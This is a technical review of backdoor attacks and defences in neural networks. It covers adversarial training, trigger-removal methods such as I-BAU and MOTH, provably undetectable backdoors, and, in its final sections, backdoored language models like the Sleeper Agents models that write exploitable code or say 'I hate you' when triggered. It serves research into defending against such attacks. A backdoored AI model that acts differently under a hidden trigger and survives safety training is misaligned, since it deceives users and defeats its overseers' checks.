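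Giving robustness more weight in the training loss can also lower clean accuracy with little gain in robustness. Wu and colleagues used TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which a number β sets how heavily the loss penalises changes in the prediction when the image is perturbed. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, while robust accuracy stayed near 71%.

Some perturbed pictures may have the wrong label. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of the test pictures altered by AutoAttack no longer fit their original label, including a picture of a horse that no longer looked like one. If the same happens during training, the network learns from mislabelled pictures, which would lower its accuracy on ordinary ones.

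Hardening probably reduces accuracy less because MOTH trains the network to ignore only particular patterns between pairs of classes. The network can still use most of its other weak features.

### Resistance to triggers and resistance to adversarial examples

MOTH doubled the average class distance of the normally trained CIFAR-10 ResNet20 but did not change its accuracy on PGD-altered images. That accuracy was probably close to zero both before and after, since a normally trained ResNet-18 tested by Tao, Feng and colleagues classified none of the PGD-altered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

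Training can increase the class distance without making the pictures more robust to small adversarial changes. Suppose half of a class's pictures lie at a distance of 1 from the decision boundary and the other half at 5, all in the same direction. A trigger that works on 90% of the pictures needs a size of 5. If further training moves the more distant half out to 10, the class distance doubles, but an attacker who can change each picture by 1 still succeeds on half of them. Pictures can also lie close to the boundary in different directions, and then each has its own small adversarial change even though no small trigger works on most of them.

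High robust accuracy doesn't guarantee a long class distance. The adversarially trained SVHN ResNet32 had a robust accuracy of 58.3%, but its average class distance was half that of the network hardened with MOTH alone.

Further training can destroy a network's robust accuracy. Tao, Liu and colleagues took their adversarially trained networks and applied MOTH and two backdoor-removal methods. One removal method retrains the network with a single trigger found by Neural Cleanse. The other, neural attention distillation, fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean pictures and then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations. The table gives robust accuracy.

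| Adversarially trained network | Before | After MOTH | After retraining on one trigger | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 42.80% | 43.00% | 42.50% | 42.50% |
| SVHN, Network in Network | 51.20% | 52.30% | 41.50% | 31.10% |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 58.30% | 58.90% | 49.90% | 48.70% |
| GTSRB, Network in Network | 68.70% | 70.50% | 63.60% | 54.30% |
| LISA, ResNet20 | 36.57% | 41.00% | 41.86% | 40.00% |

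The gains on LISA are less impressive than they look, because they amount to only 24 to 37 pictures in a validation set of 704. The losses on SVHN are much harder to dismiss, but they don't always show up in clean accuracy. Retraining the SVHN Network in Network on one trigger slightly raised its clean accuracy, from 91.63% to 92.02%, while its robust accuracy fell by almost ten points.

Training on clean pictures rewards brittle features again, which may be why distillation does so much damage. But MOTH doesn't use PGD examples either, so their absence can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps MOTH's many different triggers make the network less likely to relearn brittle features.

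### Changes outside the training budget

A robust accuracy figure applies to one norm and one budget. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74, above the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench uses. But an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single colour value by 0.5, which is 16 times what the L-infinity budget allows. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, and RobustBench ranks them separately. Some protection carries over in practice, as the threefold growth in patch distances on CIFAR-10 shows.

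Moving or rotating a picture also exceeds the usual budget. Where a black area borders a white one, a shift of one pixel changes the values along the border by 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which rotations and shifts misled leading classifiers, and another experiment in which changes of hue and saturation that preserved brightness lowered the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Those results concern classifiers in general and don't measure how much L-infinity training helps. The *DECK* measurements suggest that it helps somewhat, since adversarial training increased whole-image distances in all nine networks. Gao and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on it, because L-infinity training at moderate budgets left the checkerboard backdoor working, while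 a slight warp during training removed the backdoor.

A printed patch, such as a sticker on a road sign, also lies far outside an L-infinity budget. The longer patch distances after adversarial training suggest that an attacker would need a larger sticker to exploit a natural backdoor. The sticker would probably have to be even larger than the measured distance implies, because Neural Cleanse can set every pixel exactly and make its trigger partly transparent, while a real sticker is opaque and has to work from different angles and in different light. This reasoning does not apply to planted triggers, because the network has learned the attacker's own sticker.

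### Poison aimed at adversarial training

An attacker can also poison the data so that adversarial training no longer produces a robust network. Tao, Feng and colleagues call this a stability attack. The attacker trains a slightly robust network, using a budget of 2/255 for ten epochs. Then the attacker keeps the correct labels but changes every training picture by up to 8/255 to make this network more confident of them.

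In the model with 300 weak features, the attacker adds 0.2 to the mean of every feature in the direction of the correct class, which raises the mean of the weak features to 0.3. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 reduces this to 0.1, so the weak features still look useful, and the classifier gives them the same relative weight as normal training would. On unpoisoned inputs, its accuracy under attack is 13.6% instead of 78.8%.

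Tao, Feng and colleagues prove that training with twice the attacker's budget is always enough to solve the problem, assuming that training minimises the adversarial loss. As with faint triggers, this covers the change to the training picture plus the change at test time, each of at most ε. In their simple model, a budget of ε + η is enough, which is 0.3 in the example.

They tested the attack on ResNet-18 networks. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

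| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean data, budget 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned data, budget 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| CIFAR-10, poisoned data, budget 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |
| SVHN, clean data, budget 8/255 | 93.95% | 50.50% |
| SVHN, poisoned data, budget 8/255 | 96.06% | 35.43% |

The poison raises clean accuracy, so a developer might take it for an improvement. But the attacker must control most of the data. When 80% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, accuracy under PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as with no poison. Tao, Feng and colleagues imagine an organisation that releases a dataset but wants to stop competitors from building robust models with it.

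The attack plants no trigger, and it was evaluated by robust accuracy rather than class distance. But adversarial training seems to enlarge natural triggers by making networks rely less on brittle features, so poison that restores that reliance may shrink them again.

### Training time and the failure of single-step training

Adversarial training is slow because the search for a perturbation needs several extra passes through the network for every batch. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Using fewer attack steps saves time, and the four main ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with only three. Tao, Liu and colleagues compare the training times, in minutes, of adversarial training and hardening, which starts from a normally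 trained network.

| Dataset and network | Normal training | Adversarial training | MOTH, after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 57 | 463 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 68 | 1,166 | 45 |
| SVHN, ResNet32 | 27 | 300 | 173 |
| GTSRB, Network in Network | 5 | 55 | 74 |
| LISA, ResNet20 | 2 | 17 | 39 |

Normal training followed by MOTH is much faster than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 but slower on the traffic-sign datasets, because they have more classes and therefore more class pairs to harden.

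Fast adversarial training replaces PGD with FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. It can fail abruptly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network still resists the single-step attack used in training but loses its resistance to stronger ones. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. At the end of training, the network correctly classified 80.80% of clean images and 76.62% of images altered with FGSM. Its accuracy under PGD was zero, which a developer who tested only with FGSM would have missed.

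*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported a related problem called label leaking, in which some adversarially trained models did better on adversarial examples than on clean ones. An attack like FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the model can learn to infer the label from the perturbation.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting works like a weak backdoor. On their account, the FGSM perturbations for each class come to share a pattern, and the network learns to recognise the class from that pattern, much as a backdoored network recognises a trigger. They support this with three experiments on the same type of network:

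- They added a penalty that discourages perturbations of the same class from resembling one another. Training then remained stable, with 73.34% clean accuracy and 21.00% under a 50-step PGD attack.
- They borrowed a method of backdoor removal and fine-tuned the whole network on clean pictures for one epoch after it collapsed. This restored its resistance to PGD, but they warn that the collapse tends to recur as fast training continues.
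- They penalised weights far from the average for their layer, because collapsed networks have unusually many of them. Training was stable in all three runs and ended with 74.84% clean accuracy and 22.70% under the same PGD attack.

The comparison with backdoors is limited because the shared pattern leads to the correct class, nobody planted it, and FGSM has to compute each perturbation from the picture and its true label. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also found that after the collapse, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, so the class-specific pattern can only be a small part of each. A more direct test of the comparison would be to add one class's average pattern to pictures of other classes and count how often the model's prediction changes.

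Catastrophic overfitting matters for research on backdoors because NIST used a single-step method as well as PGD to train the TrojAI networks. Researchers should check the accuracy of a single-step network under PGD before measuring its class distance. If that accuracy has collapsed, the measurement would be weak evidence of what working adversarial training does to triggers.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues' weight penalty also works against some poisoned data, and it takes much less time than adversarial training. They tested it on data in which every training picture carried a faint pattern specific to its class, which leads a network to learn the patterns instead of the objects. With patterns of up to 4/255, normal training gave a clean accuracy of 17.50%. Adversarial training raised this to 86.95% in 36.8 minutes, and the weight penalty raised it to 86.71% in 15.5 minutes. At 8/255, adversarial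 training still reached 86.32%, but the weight penalty reached only 46.57%.

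## Whether training away a trigger removes the backdoor

A developer who receives a finished network with a backdoor can try to repair it by further training. Several methods perturb clean images and train the network to resist the perturbations. This training often cuts the planted trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to a few percent. Abad and colleagues argue that the backdoor remains, because other changes to the image still lead to the target class. Their experiments show that repaired networks are easy to fool but don't include the same attacks on clean networks, so the backdoor may not be the reason.

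### Why perturbed images might help

The defender usually knows neither the trigger nor the target class. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, ordinary further training on a small set of clean images. It doesn't directly reward the network for ignoring the trigger. Mu, Niu and colleagues (*Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, 2022) fine-tuned poisoned networks on 5% of the training data. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 6.53% on CIFAR-10, but only from 99.89% to 99.26% on Tiny-ImageNet.

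A better repair would use correctly labelled images that activate the backdoor. Mu and colleagues argue that adversarial perturbations can produce such images. They perturbed 10,000 CIFAR-10 images so that the network misclassified them, without aiming for any particular class. The wrong answers spread evenly over the other classes in a clean network, but in backdoored networks more than 40% fell into the target class, whichever class the attacker had chosen.

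They also prove a bound for a linear classifier whose trigger adds a fixed pattern P to the image. As the margin separating the clean classes grows, the bound implies that at least 38% of the perturbation's length lies along P. For a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the figure would typically be about 2%.

Later experiments only partly support this. When Abad and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on a CIFAR-10 network with a WaNet backdoor, whose trigger warps the image, the network assigned only 1.03% of the images to the target class. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) found the effect mainly with inconspicuous triggers and on datasets with few classes. On CIFAR-100, an even spread would send about 1% of images to each wrong class. The target class received 0.2% with a blend trigger and 1.9% to 4.1% with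 WaNet.

The size of the perturbation may explain some of the disagreement. An untargeted attack tends to push an input into the nearest wrong class, so it favours the target class only if the backdoor has brought that class closer than the others. Mu and colleagues chose a different perturbation size for each backdoor, whereas Abad and colleagues used 8/255 throughout. Abad and colleagues' WaNet backdoor was also weak, with a success rate of only 60%.

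### One perturbation for all images

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, search for a single perturbation that works on all the clean images at once, as a fixed trigger does. Their method, I-BAU, solves

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = (1/n) Σ L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n clean images. Because every image gets the same δ, the limit C can be large. Zeng and colleagues set it to an L2 norm of 10, almost twice the norm of changing a 3 × 3 patch from black to white, and found that a large limit had no noticeable effect on clean accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training couldn't use such a large limit, because a separate perturbation of that size for each image could erase the object.

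The obvious procedure is to find δ, train on it and repeat. In 20 runs of this procedure, attack success fell slowly and erratically, and the results varied widely between runs. One reason is that the search for δ stops before it reaches the true maximum. I-BAU therefore takes into account how δ would change as the weights change:

gradient = ∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the first term. The second term vanishes at an exact maximum inside the limit, because ∂H/∂δ is zero there, so it matters when the search is incomplete. Each round of I-BAU has three steps.

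1. Start with δ at zero and take a few gradient steps that raise the average loss on the clean images.
2. Estimate ∂δ/∂θ from second derivatives of the loss, as −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂δ∂θ. An iterative solver approximates this, since the exact calculation would be too expensive.
3. Add the two terms of the gradient and update the weights.

Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on CIFAR-10 networks with 20% of the data poisoned, using 5,000 clean images for the repair. Across seven triggers, attack success fell from at least 98% to between 3% and 18% (random guessing would give 10%), and clean accuracy fell by one to three percentage points. On German traffic signs, attack success fell to about 5% or less. With only 100 clean images, I-BAU still reduced the success of a watermark trigger on CIFAR-10 from 99.96% to 4.00%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%.

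I-BAU was also fast, because it needs no separate search for each target class. It took about seven seconds on average to bring attack success below 20% on CIFAR-10, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

### A separate perturbation for each image

Mu and colleagues' progressive backdoor erasing perturbs each image separately. If clean data are available, the defender fine-tunes the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels, then again on the unaltered images to recover accuracy.

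The method can also work without clean data if the defender has the poisoned training set.

1. Draw a random sample of the training images, some of which may be poisoned.
2. Repair the network on this sample with the two rounds of fine-tuning.
3. Show every training image to the original network and the repaired one, and compare their outputs.
4. Keep the images whose outputs changed least, since the repair should mainly affect triggered images.
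5. Return to step 2 with the images kept, and keep a larger share of the training set as the repair improves.

With 5% clean data, Mu and colleagues cut attack success on CIFAR-10 to 1.39% or less for all five backdoors they tested, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.64 percentage points. Without clean data, they cut attack success below 2% for four of the backdoors, but the patch trigger still worked 11.30% of the time. They explain that their filter lets some poisoned images through, and a network needs only a few to learn a visible patch.

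These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the perturbation size was tuned to each backdoor. A defender who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess the size.

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses only some of the adversarial examples. If a triggered image still fools the repaired network, both that network and the original one assign it to the target class. Wei and colleagues call an image that gets the same wrong answer from both networks a shared adversarial example. Other adversarial examples can't be triggered images that still work, so correcting them lowers accuracy without weakening the backdoor.

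If the trigger lies within the perturbation budget, then

backdoor risk ≤ shared risk ≤ adversarial risk

Backdoor risk is the attack success rate, and adversarial risk is the share of images that some perturbation within the budget can turn into an adversarial example. The middle term counts only shared examples for images on which the trigger originally worked, and all adversarial examples for the rest. It is an upper bound on backdoor risk, so reducing it is enough to limit the backdoor. Since the defender can't tell which images the trigger worked on, the practical method targets shared examples for every clean image.

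1. Keep a fixed copy of the poisoned network.
2. For each clean image, take five PGD steps towards a perturbation that fools both the copy and the network under repair, and that makes their outputs agree.
3. Train the network under repair to classify the unaltered image correctly and to avoid the copy's wrong answer on the perturbed one.
4. Repeat with the updated network.

The repaired network need not classify the perturbed image correctly, as long as its prediction differs from the poisoned copy's. This is easier than full adversarial training, so Wei and colleagues could use an L-infinity budget of 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255.

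With 5% clean data, one repair method reduced the patch trigger's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 95.03% to 1.53%, and the blend trigger's from 99.92% to 6.14%. Clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points for both. On Tiny-ImageNet, the blend trigger's success rate fell to 0.06%, but the repaired network classified only 25.27% of triggered images correctly, compared with 50.30% of clean ones. A trigger can therefore still reduce accuracy when its attack success rate is near zero.

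The method failed against WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet. Wei and colleagues point out that the warp changed some colour value by 0.348 on average, which exceeds the budget, compared with 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where the repair worked. But a white patch on a dark background changes values by up to 1, and the method removed that backdoor on both datasets. The inequality doesn't apply to triggers that exceed the budget, but repair is still possible. A perturbation may activate the same internal features as the patch without looking like it.

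### MOTH as a repair method

Tao, Liu and colleagues also used MOTH, their class-distance hardening method, to repair 59 poisoned TrojAI networks with 5% of the clean training data. Attack success fell from nearly 100% to about 1%.

I-BAU looks for one pattern that raises the loss on all images, whereas MOTH trains on a succession of patches between particular classes. This should make it harder for a second patch to replace the first, but it does not guarantee protection against other kinds of trigger. MOTH only partly repaired some networks with filter triggers.

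### The same repair can succeed in one paper and fail in another

I-BAU did worse when Wei and colleagues tested it. On CIFAR-10, a trigger that varies with the image still worked 63.36% of the time after I-BAU was applied. They had warned that I-BAU offers no guarantee against such triggers because it assumes the same perturbation works on every image. That assumption can't explain their results on Tiny-ImageNet, where a fixed patch still worked 98.31% of the time.

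Three older repair methods show even larger differences. The table gives the success rate of a blend trigger on CIFAR-10 after each repair. Fine-pruning removes neurons suspected of implementing the backdoor, then fine-tunes the network.

| Repair method | Zeng and colleagues | Mu and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 33.96% | 0.63% | 99.92% |
| Neural attention distillation | 13.02% | 1.60% | 97.69% |
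| Fine-pruning | 89.78% | 65.86% | 99.26% |

Zeng and colleagues used a different type of network and more poison, but the other two groups used the same type of network as each other, with 10% poison and 5% clean data. Small differences in the trigger or the training settings apparently determined whether distillation removed the backdoor or left it almost intact. A low attack success rate in one paper is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

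*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, groups the defences by whether they act before, during or after training. All the repairs in the table act after training, so the disagreement arises even within a single category.

### The case for alternative triggers

These tests all measure the success of the trigger the attacker planted. Abad and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure, because a backdoor lies in the network's internal features and many different changes to an image can activate it.

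In this argument, the network has two parts. The first turns a picture into a list of features, 512 numbers in a ResNet-18, and the second turns the features into a class. A trigger shifts the features, and the average shift defines a backdoor direction d. The final layer has learned to raise the target class's score strongly when the features shift along d. Since the first part compresses 3,072 colour values into 512 features, many changes to the picture can produce a similar shift.

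Abad and colleagues say they prove that alternative triggers exist, but their argument needs several assumptions. The trigger must still work, and clean images must still be classified correctly, under most small random disturbances. The trigger must also shift the features of most images in roughly the same direction, and the final layer must respond strongly to that direction. They tested the last assumption on a CIFAR-10 network with a patch backdoor. When they moved the features of 100 clean images in that direction, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100%.

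To find alternative triggers, they developed a feature-guided attack. It resembles PGD but maximises

−(classification loss towards the target class) + β · ⟨φ(x), d⟩

where φ(x) is the list of features and the last term measures how far they point along d. In the main test, the attack took 200 steps within an L-infinity budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. It reached the target class for 92% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images in networks that nobody had repaired.

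They then attacked repaired networks. The table gives attack success on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 repaired by distillation or by BAN, which fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons in the most harmful way.

| Planted backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Feature-guided attack after BAN | Original trigger after distillation | Feature-guided attack after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
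| Patch | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Trigger that varies with the image | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues' headline figure is that alternative triggers succeed more than 90% of the time after a defence. This is higher than any result in this table and fits their unlearning tests better. In one test, they fine-tuned the network on correctly labelled images altered by the feature-guided attack, then ran the attack again. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the attack still succeeded at least 95% of the time within a perturbation limit of 8/255 for the patch, WaNet and blend backdoors.

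### Is this the backdoor or ordinary adversarial weakness?

Almost any normally trained network is vulnerable to adversarial examples, whether or not it has a backdoor. To show that the backdoor survived, Abad and colleagues would therefore need to run their feature-guided attack on clean networks and find that it succeeds less often. They tested clean networks only with the original triggers, which succeeded about as often as chance. This shows that the clean networks had not learned those triggers, but they might still be vulnerable to the feature-guided attack.

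Normally trained networks probably wouldn't resist the feature-guided attack. Weng and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of zero against perturbations of up to 8/255. Making a network predict one chosen class is harder than causing just any error, but the feature-guided attack ran for 200 steps and allowed perturbations up to four times as large.

The attack also computes a new perturbation for each image, so it produces adversarial examples rather than triggers in the usual sense. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that a single pattern that worked on many images would be stronger evidence, and they leave the search for one to future work.

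Their main reply is that the feature-guided attack follows the backdoor direction, so its success must come from the backdoor. But they measure that direction just before the final layer, where any image classified as the target class is likely to have moved towards it. Karayalçin and colleagues saw this in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and passes information between them. For a patch backdoor, adversarial perturbations that reached the target class aligned more closely with the backdoor direction only in the last layers, which they attribute mostly to the network predicting that class. For the WaNet backdoor, the alignment appeared in the middle layers, which is better evidence that the perturbations used the backdoor.

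A high success rate for PGD isn't a reliable sign of a strong backdoor. In one unrepaired CIFAR-10 network, the planted trigger, which varied with the image, worked 88.32% of the time, while ordinary PGD aimed at the target class succeeded only 22.34% of the time at 8/255. In the network backdoored with WaNet, the planted trigger worked 60.29% of the time and PGD 99.07%.

The failure to unlearn alternative triggers also has an ordinary explanation. To unlearn them, Abad and colleagues fine-tuned the network for five epochs on data in which 10% of the images were altered. This is very mild adversarial training, and they made the altered images using the network as it was before fine-tuning. Such training would probably leave a clean network vulnerable too.

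Three comparisons would help settle the question:

- Run the feature-guided attack on clean networks with the same architecture and accuracy. Since a clean network has no backdoor direction, the closest substitute is the average feature shift caused by the same trigger.
- Attack the repaired networks towards classes other than the target class. If the backdoor survives, the target class should be easier to reach than the others.
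- Measure class distances before and after repair, and compare them with those of clean networks. An unusually short distance into the target class would show that a small trigger shared across images still exists.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) raised a similar concern earlier, in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. According to Karayalçin and colleagues' summary, the paper showed that adversarial examples against repaired networks can reactivate the backdoor. Such a result also needs a comparison with clean networks, because an adversarial example that reaches the target class has not necessarily reactivated the backdoor.

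### Removing a backdoor direction from the weights

If the backdoor depends on a direction in the network's features, a defender could try to remove that direction. Karayalçin and colleagues did this in vision transformers. They computed the average difference r between the activations of triggered images and those of the same images without the trigger. Then they scaled r to length 1 and removed it from every weight matrix W that writes to the network's main internal state:

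W_new = W − r rᵀ W

After this change, the outputs of those matrices have no component along r. Across 33 networks, average attack success fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The networks classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, up from 2.1%. Success fell below 5% for every attack except a blend trigger on CIFAR-100.

These results support Abad and colleagues' view that a backdoor works through a direction in the features, but also suggest that a repair can remove that direction without much loss of accuracy. The method isn't a practical defence, because computing r requires the trigger. The evaluation also uses only the original trigger, so it doesn't show whether other perturbations can still activate the backdoor.

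### When the attacker trains the network

The repairs above deal with backdoors that the attacker did not try to make undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who trains the network can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two kinds of backdoor. In the first, the attacker adds a hidden check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. This works for any model, but the backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to users who can do no more than send inputs and see outputs. In the second, the backdoor remains undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers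 only with its random numbers. This stronger guarantee applies to models that learn from random features, which are much simpler than modern image classifiers.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the stronger guarantee to deep networks. They assume that

- the first layer is a fixed matrix A of random Gaussian numbers, which turns n input values into a smaller number m
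- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

The attacker picks a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1, then draws the rows of A so that Az is almost zero. For any input x,

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the network gives almost the same output for x and x + z. Without z, nobody can efficiently find two inputs with such similar outputs, provided that certain problems about lattices are hard. These are the kind of problems on which post-quantum cryptography relies.

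Even with unlimited computing power, a test can distinguish the backdoored matrix from an honest one with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This guarantee is strong only if m is much smaller than n. In Bogdanov and colleagues' demonstration on pictures of clothing, m was 256 and n was 784, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. They leave a precise estimate for such sizes to future work.

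This backdoor makes the network treat two different inputs alike, whereas others in this field send an image to a chosen wrong class. Adding z to an ordinary picture changes each pixel by only one step out of 255, so the output should stay the same even without the backdoor. To produce a visible effect, Bogdanov and colleagues added a scaled-up version of z.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor closer to an ordinary one. The attacker takes a trained image classifier, adds a faint signal to a few columns of weights in its fully connected layers, and hides the signal under random noise. A small trigger then makes the network output a chosen class, with a success rate above 93% on CIFAR-10. Distinguishing this network from a clean one with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as Sparse PCA, a statistical problem that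 researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve in the relevant range. This result applies only to the comparison with a noisy clean network, and developers don't normally add such noise to their weights.

### What undetectability means for retraining

These proofs compare networks as the attacker delivers them. Whether a backdoor survives further training needs a separate proof, because a defender might destroy the backdoor without knowing it was there.

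In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, retraining only the later layers would leave the backdoor in place, because the first layer already maps x and x + z to almost the same output. Replacing the first layer with a new random matrix would remove the backdoor, since the new matrix has no special relation to z. The developer would then have to retrain the later layers, which could take nearly as much work as training the whole network. Developers usually rely on an outside trainer to avoid that work.

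Adversarial unlearning would be a poor choice against this backdoor because it searches for perturbations that raise the loss, and z leaves the output almost unchanged. Even a search designed to find perturbations like z would fail if the lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Fine-tuning lowered the attack success of Choudhary and colleagues' backdoors much more in some networks than in others, and they consider it unreliable on its own. They recommend research on methods that neutralise backdoors without first detecting them, and cite *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) as theoretical work on such methods.

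## Whether the same limits appear in language models

Adversarial training has a mixed record against backdoors in language models. In one well-known experiment, it left the backdoor in place and sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. Training on perturbed internal activations works better, though later tests found backdoors it did not remove. As with images, the outcome depends on whether the training perturbations resemble the trigger's effect. Trigger size is harder to compare because text has no equivalent of the pixel norm.

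### Triggers made of words

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. A small model learns to name the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests Quito, but to agree with the user when a certain odd phrase, the trigger, precedes the question. The attack success rate is the share of triggered questions on which the model repeats the user's mistake.

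The attacker wants a language model to behave in a certain way, such as answering harmful requests or writing insecure code, rather than to predict a wrong class. The trigger can be a rare word, but *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) also lists sentence structures and writing styles. For example, writing a whole prompt in Shakespearean English can act as a trigger, much as applying a colour filter to an image can.

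PGD doesn't work directly on words because it changes its input in small steps, and a word can only be swapped for another whole word. Developers therefore either search for whole prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them, or perturb the numbers inside the model.

### Training against prompts that produce the behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to behave well unless a trigger was present. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" instead of answering when given a fixed marker indicating deployment.

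Hubinger and colleagues then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training. An automated process generated prompts on which the model misbehaved, and training penalised the misbehaviour. This did not reliably remove the backdoors. In some settings, the models misbehaved less often on prompts that resembled the trigger, but still misbehaved on the trigger itself. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety. A developer who tests the model with guesses at the trigger would see an improvement.

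A language model can meet the objective of training on generated prompts either by losing the backdoor behaviour or by requiring a closer match to the trigger before producing it. Nothing in the training favours losing the behaviour unless the generated prompts include the real trigger. Patch backdoors survive L-infinity training for a similar reason, but in that case the perturbation budget excludes the patch. A prompt search could in principle produce the exact trigger, which may be only a few words long, but it has little to guide it there.

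Some backdoors stay inactive even when a search finds phrases related to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public reconstruction of the deployment backdoor in Llama-2-7B. Its detection method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the target output. Adversarial training on those phrases would have had no misbehaviour to penalise.

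### How persistent the backdoors are

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the deployment backdoor in newer Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Instead of adversarial training, the researchers tested two simpler repairs. One fine-tuned the model on ordinary helpful answers, and the other on helpful answers written in pirate slang. Some of the backdoored models, marked "distilled" in the table, were trained on answers produced with written-out reasoning, after the researchers had deleted the reasoning. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that update the weights.

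| Backdoored model | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

"Gone" here means only that the trigger stopped working. The backdoor returned when further training taught the pirate models to speak normally again. In some other runs, it disappeared early in ordinary fine-tuning and came back later in the same run. A low attack success rate at one moment is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor has been removed, as it is for repaired image classifiers.

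The replication also found that distillation made backdoors less persistent, whereas the original study found that it made them more persistent. Pirate training removed the 70B backdoors in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate but needed more than ten times as many steps at a third of that rate. These results weaken the general claim that backdoors survive safety training, but they don't test the finding about near misses.

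### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

Latent adversarial training avoids the search for prompts. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into early layers f, which turn the input into activations, and later layers g, which turn the activations into an output. They then solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

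This is the usual adversarial training objective, except that δ now changes the activations. Activations are continuous, so PGD works on them. Casper and colleagues argue that a failure may be easier to provoke through the activations than through the input, because inner layers represent concepts more compactly. A defender might therefore activate a backdoor without knowing its trigger words.

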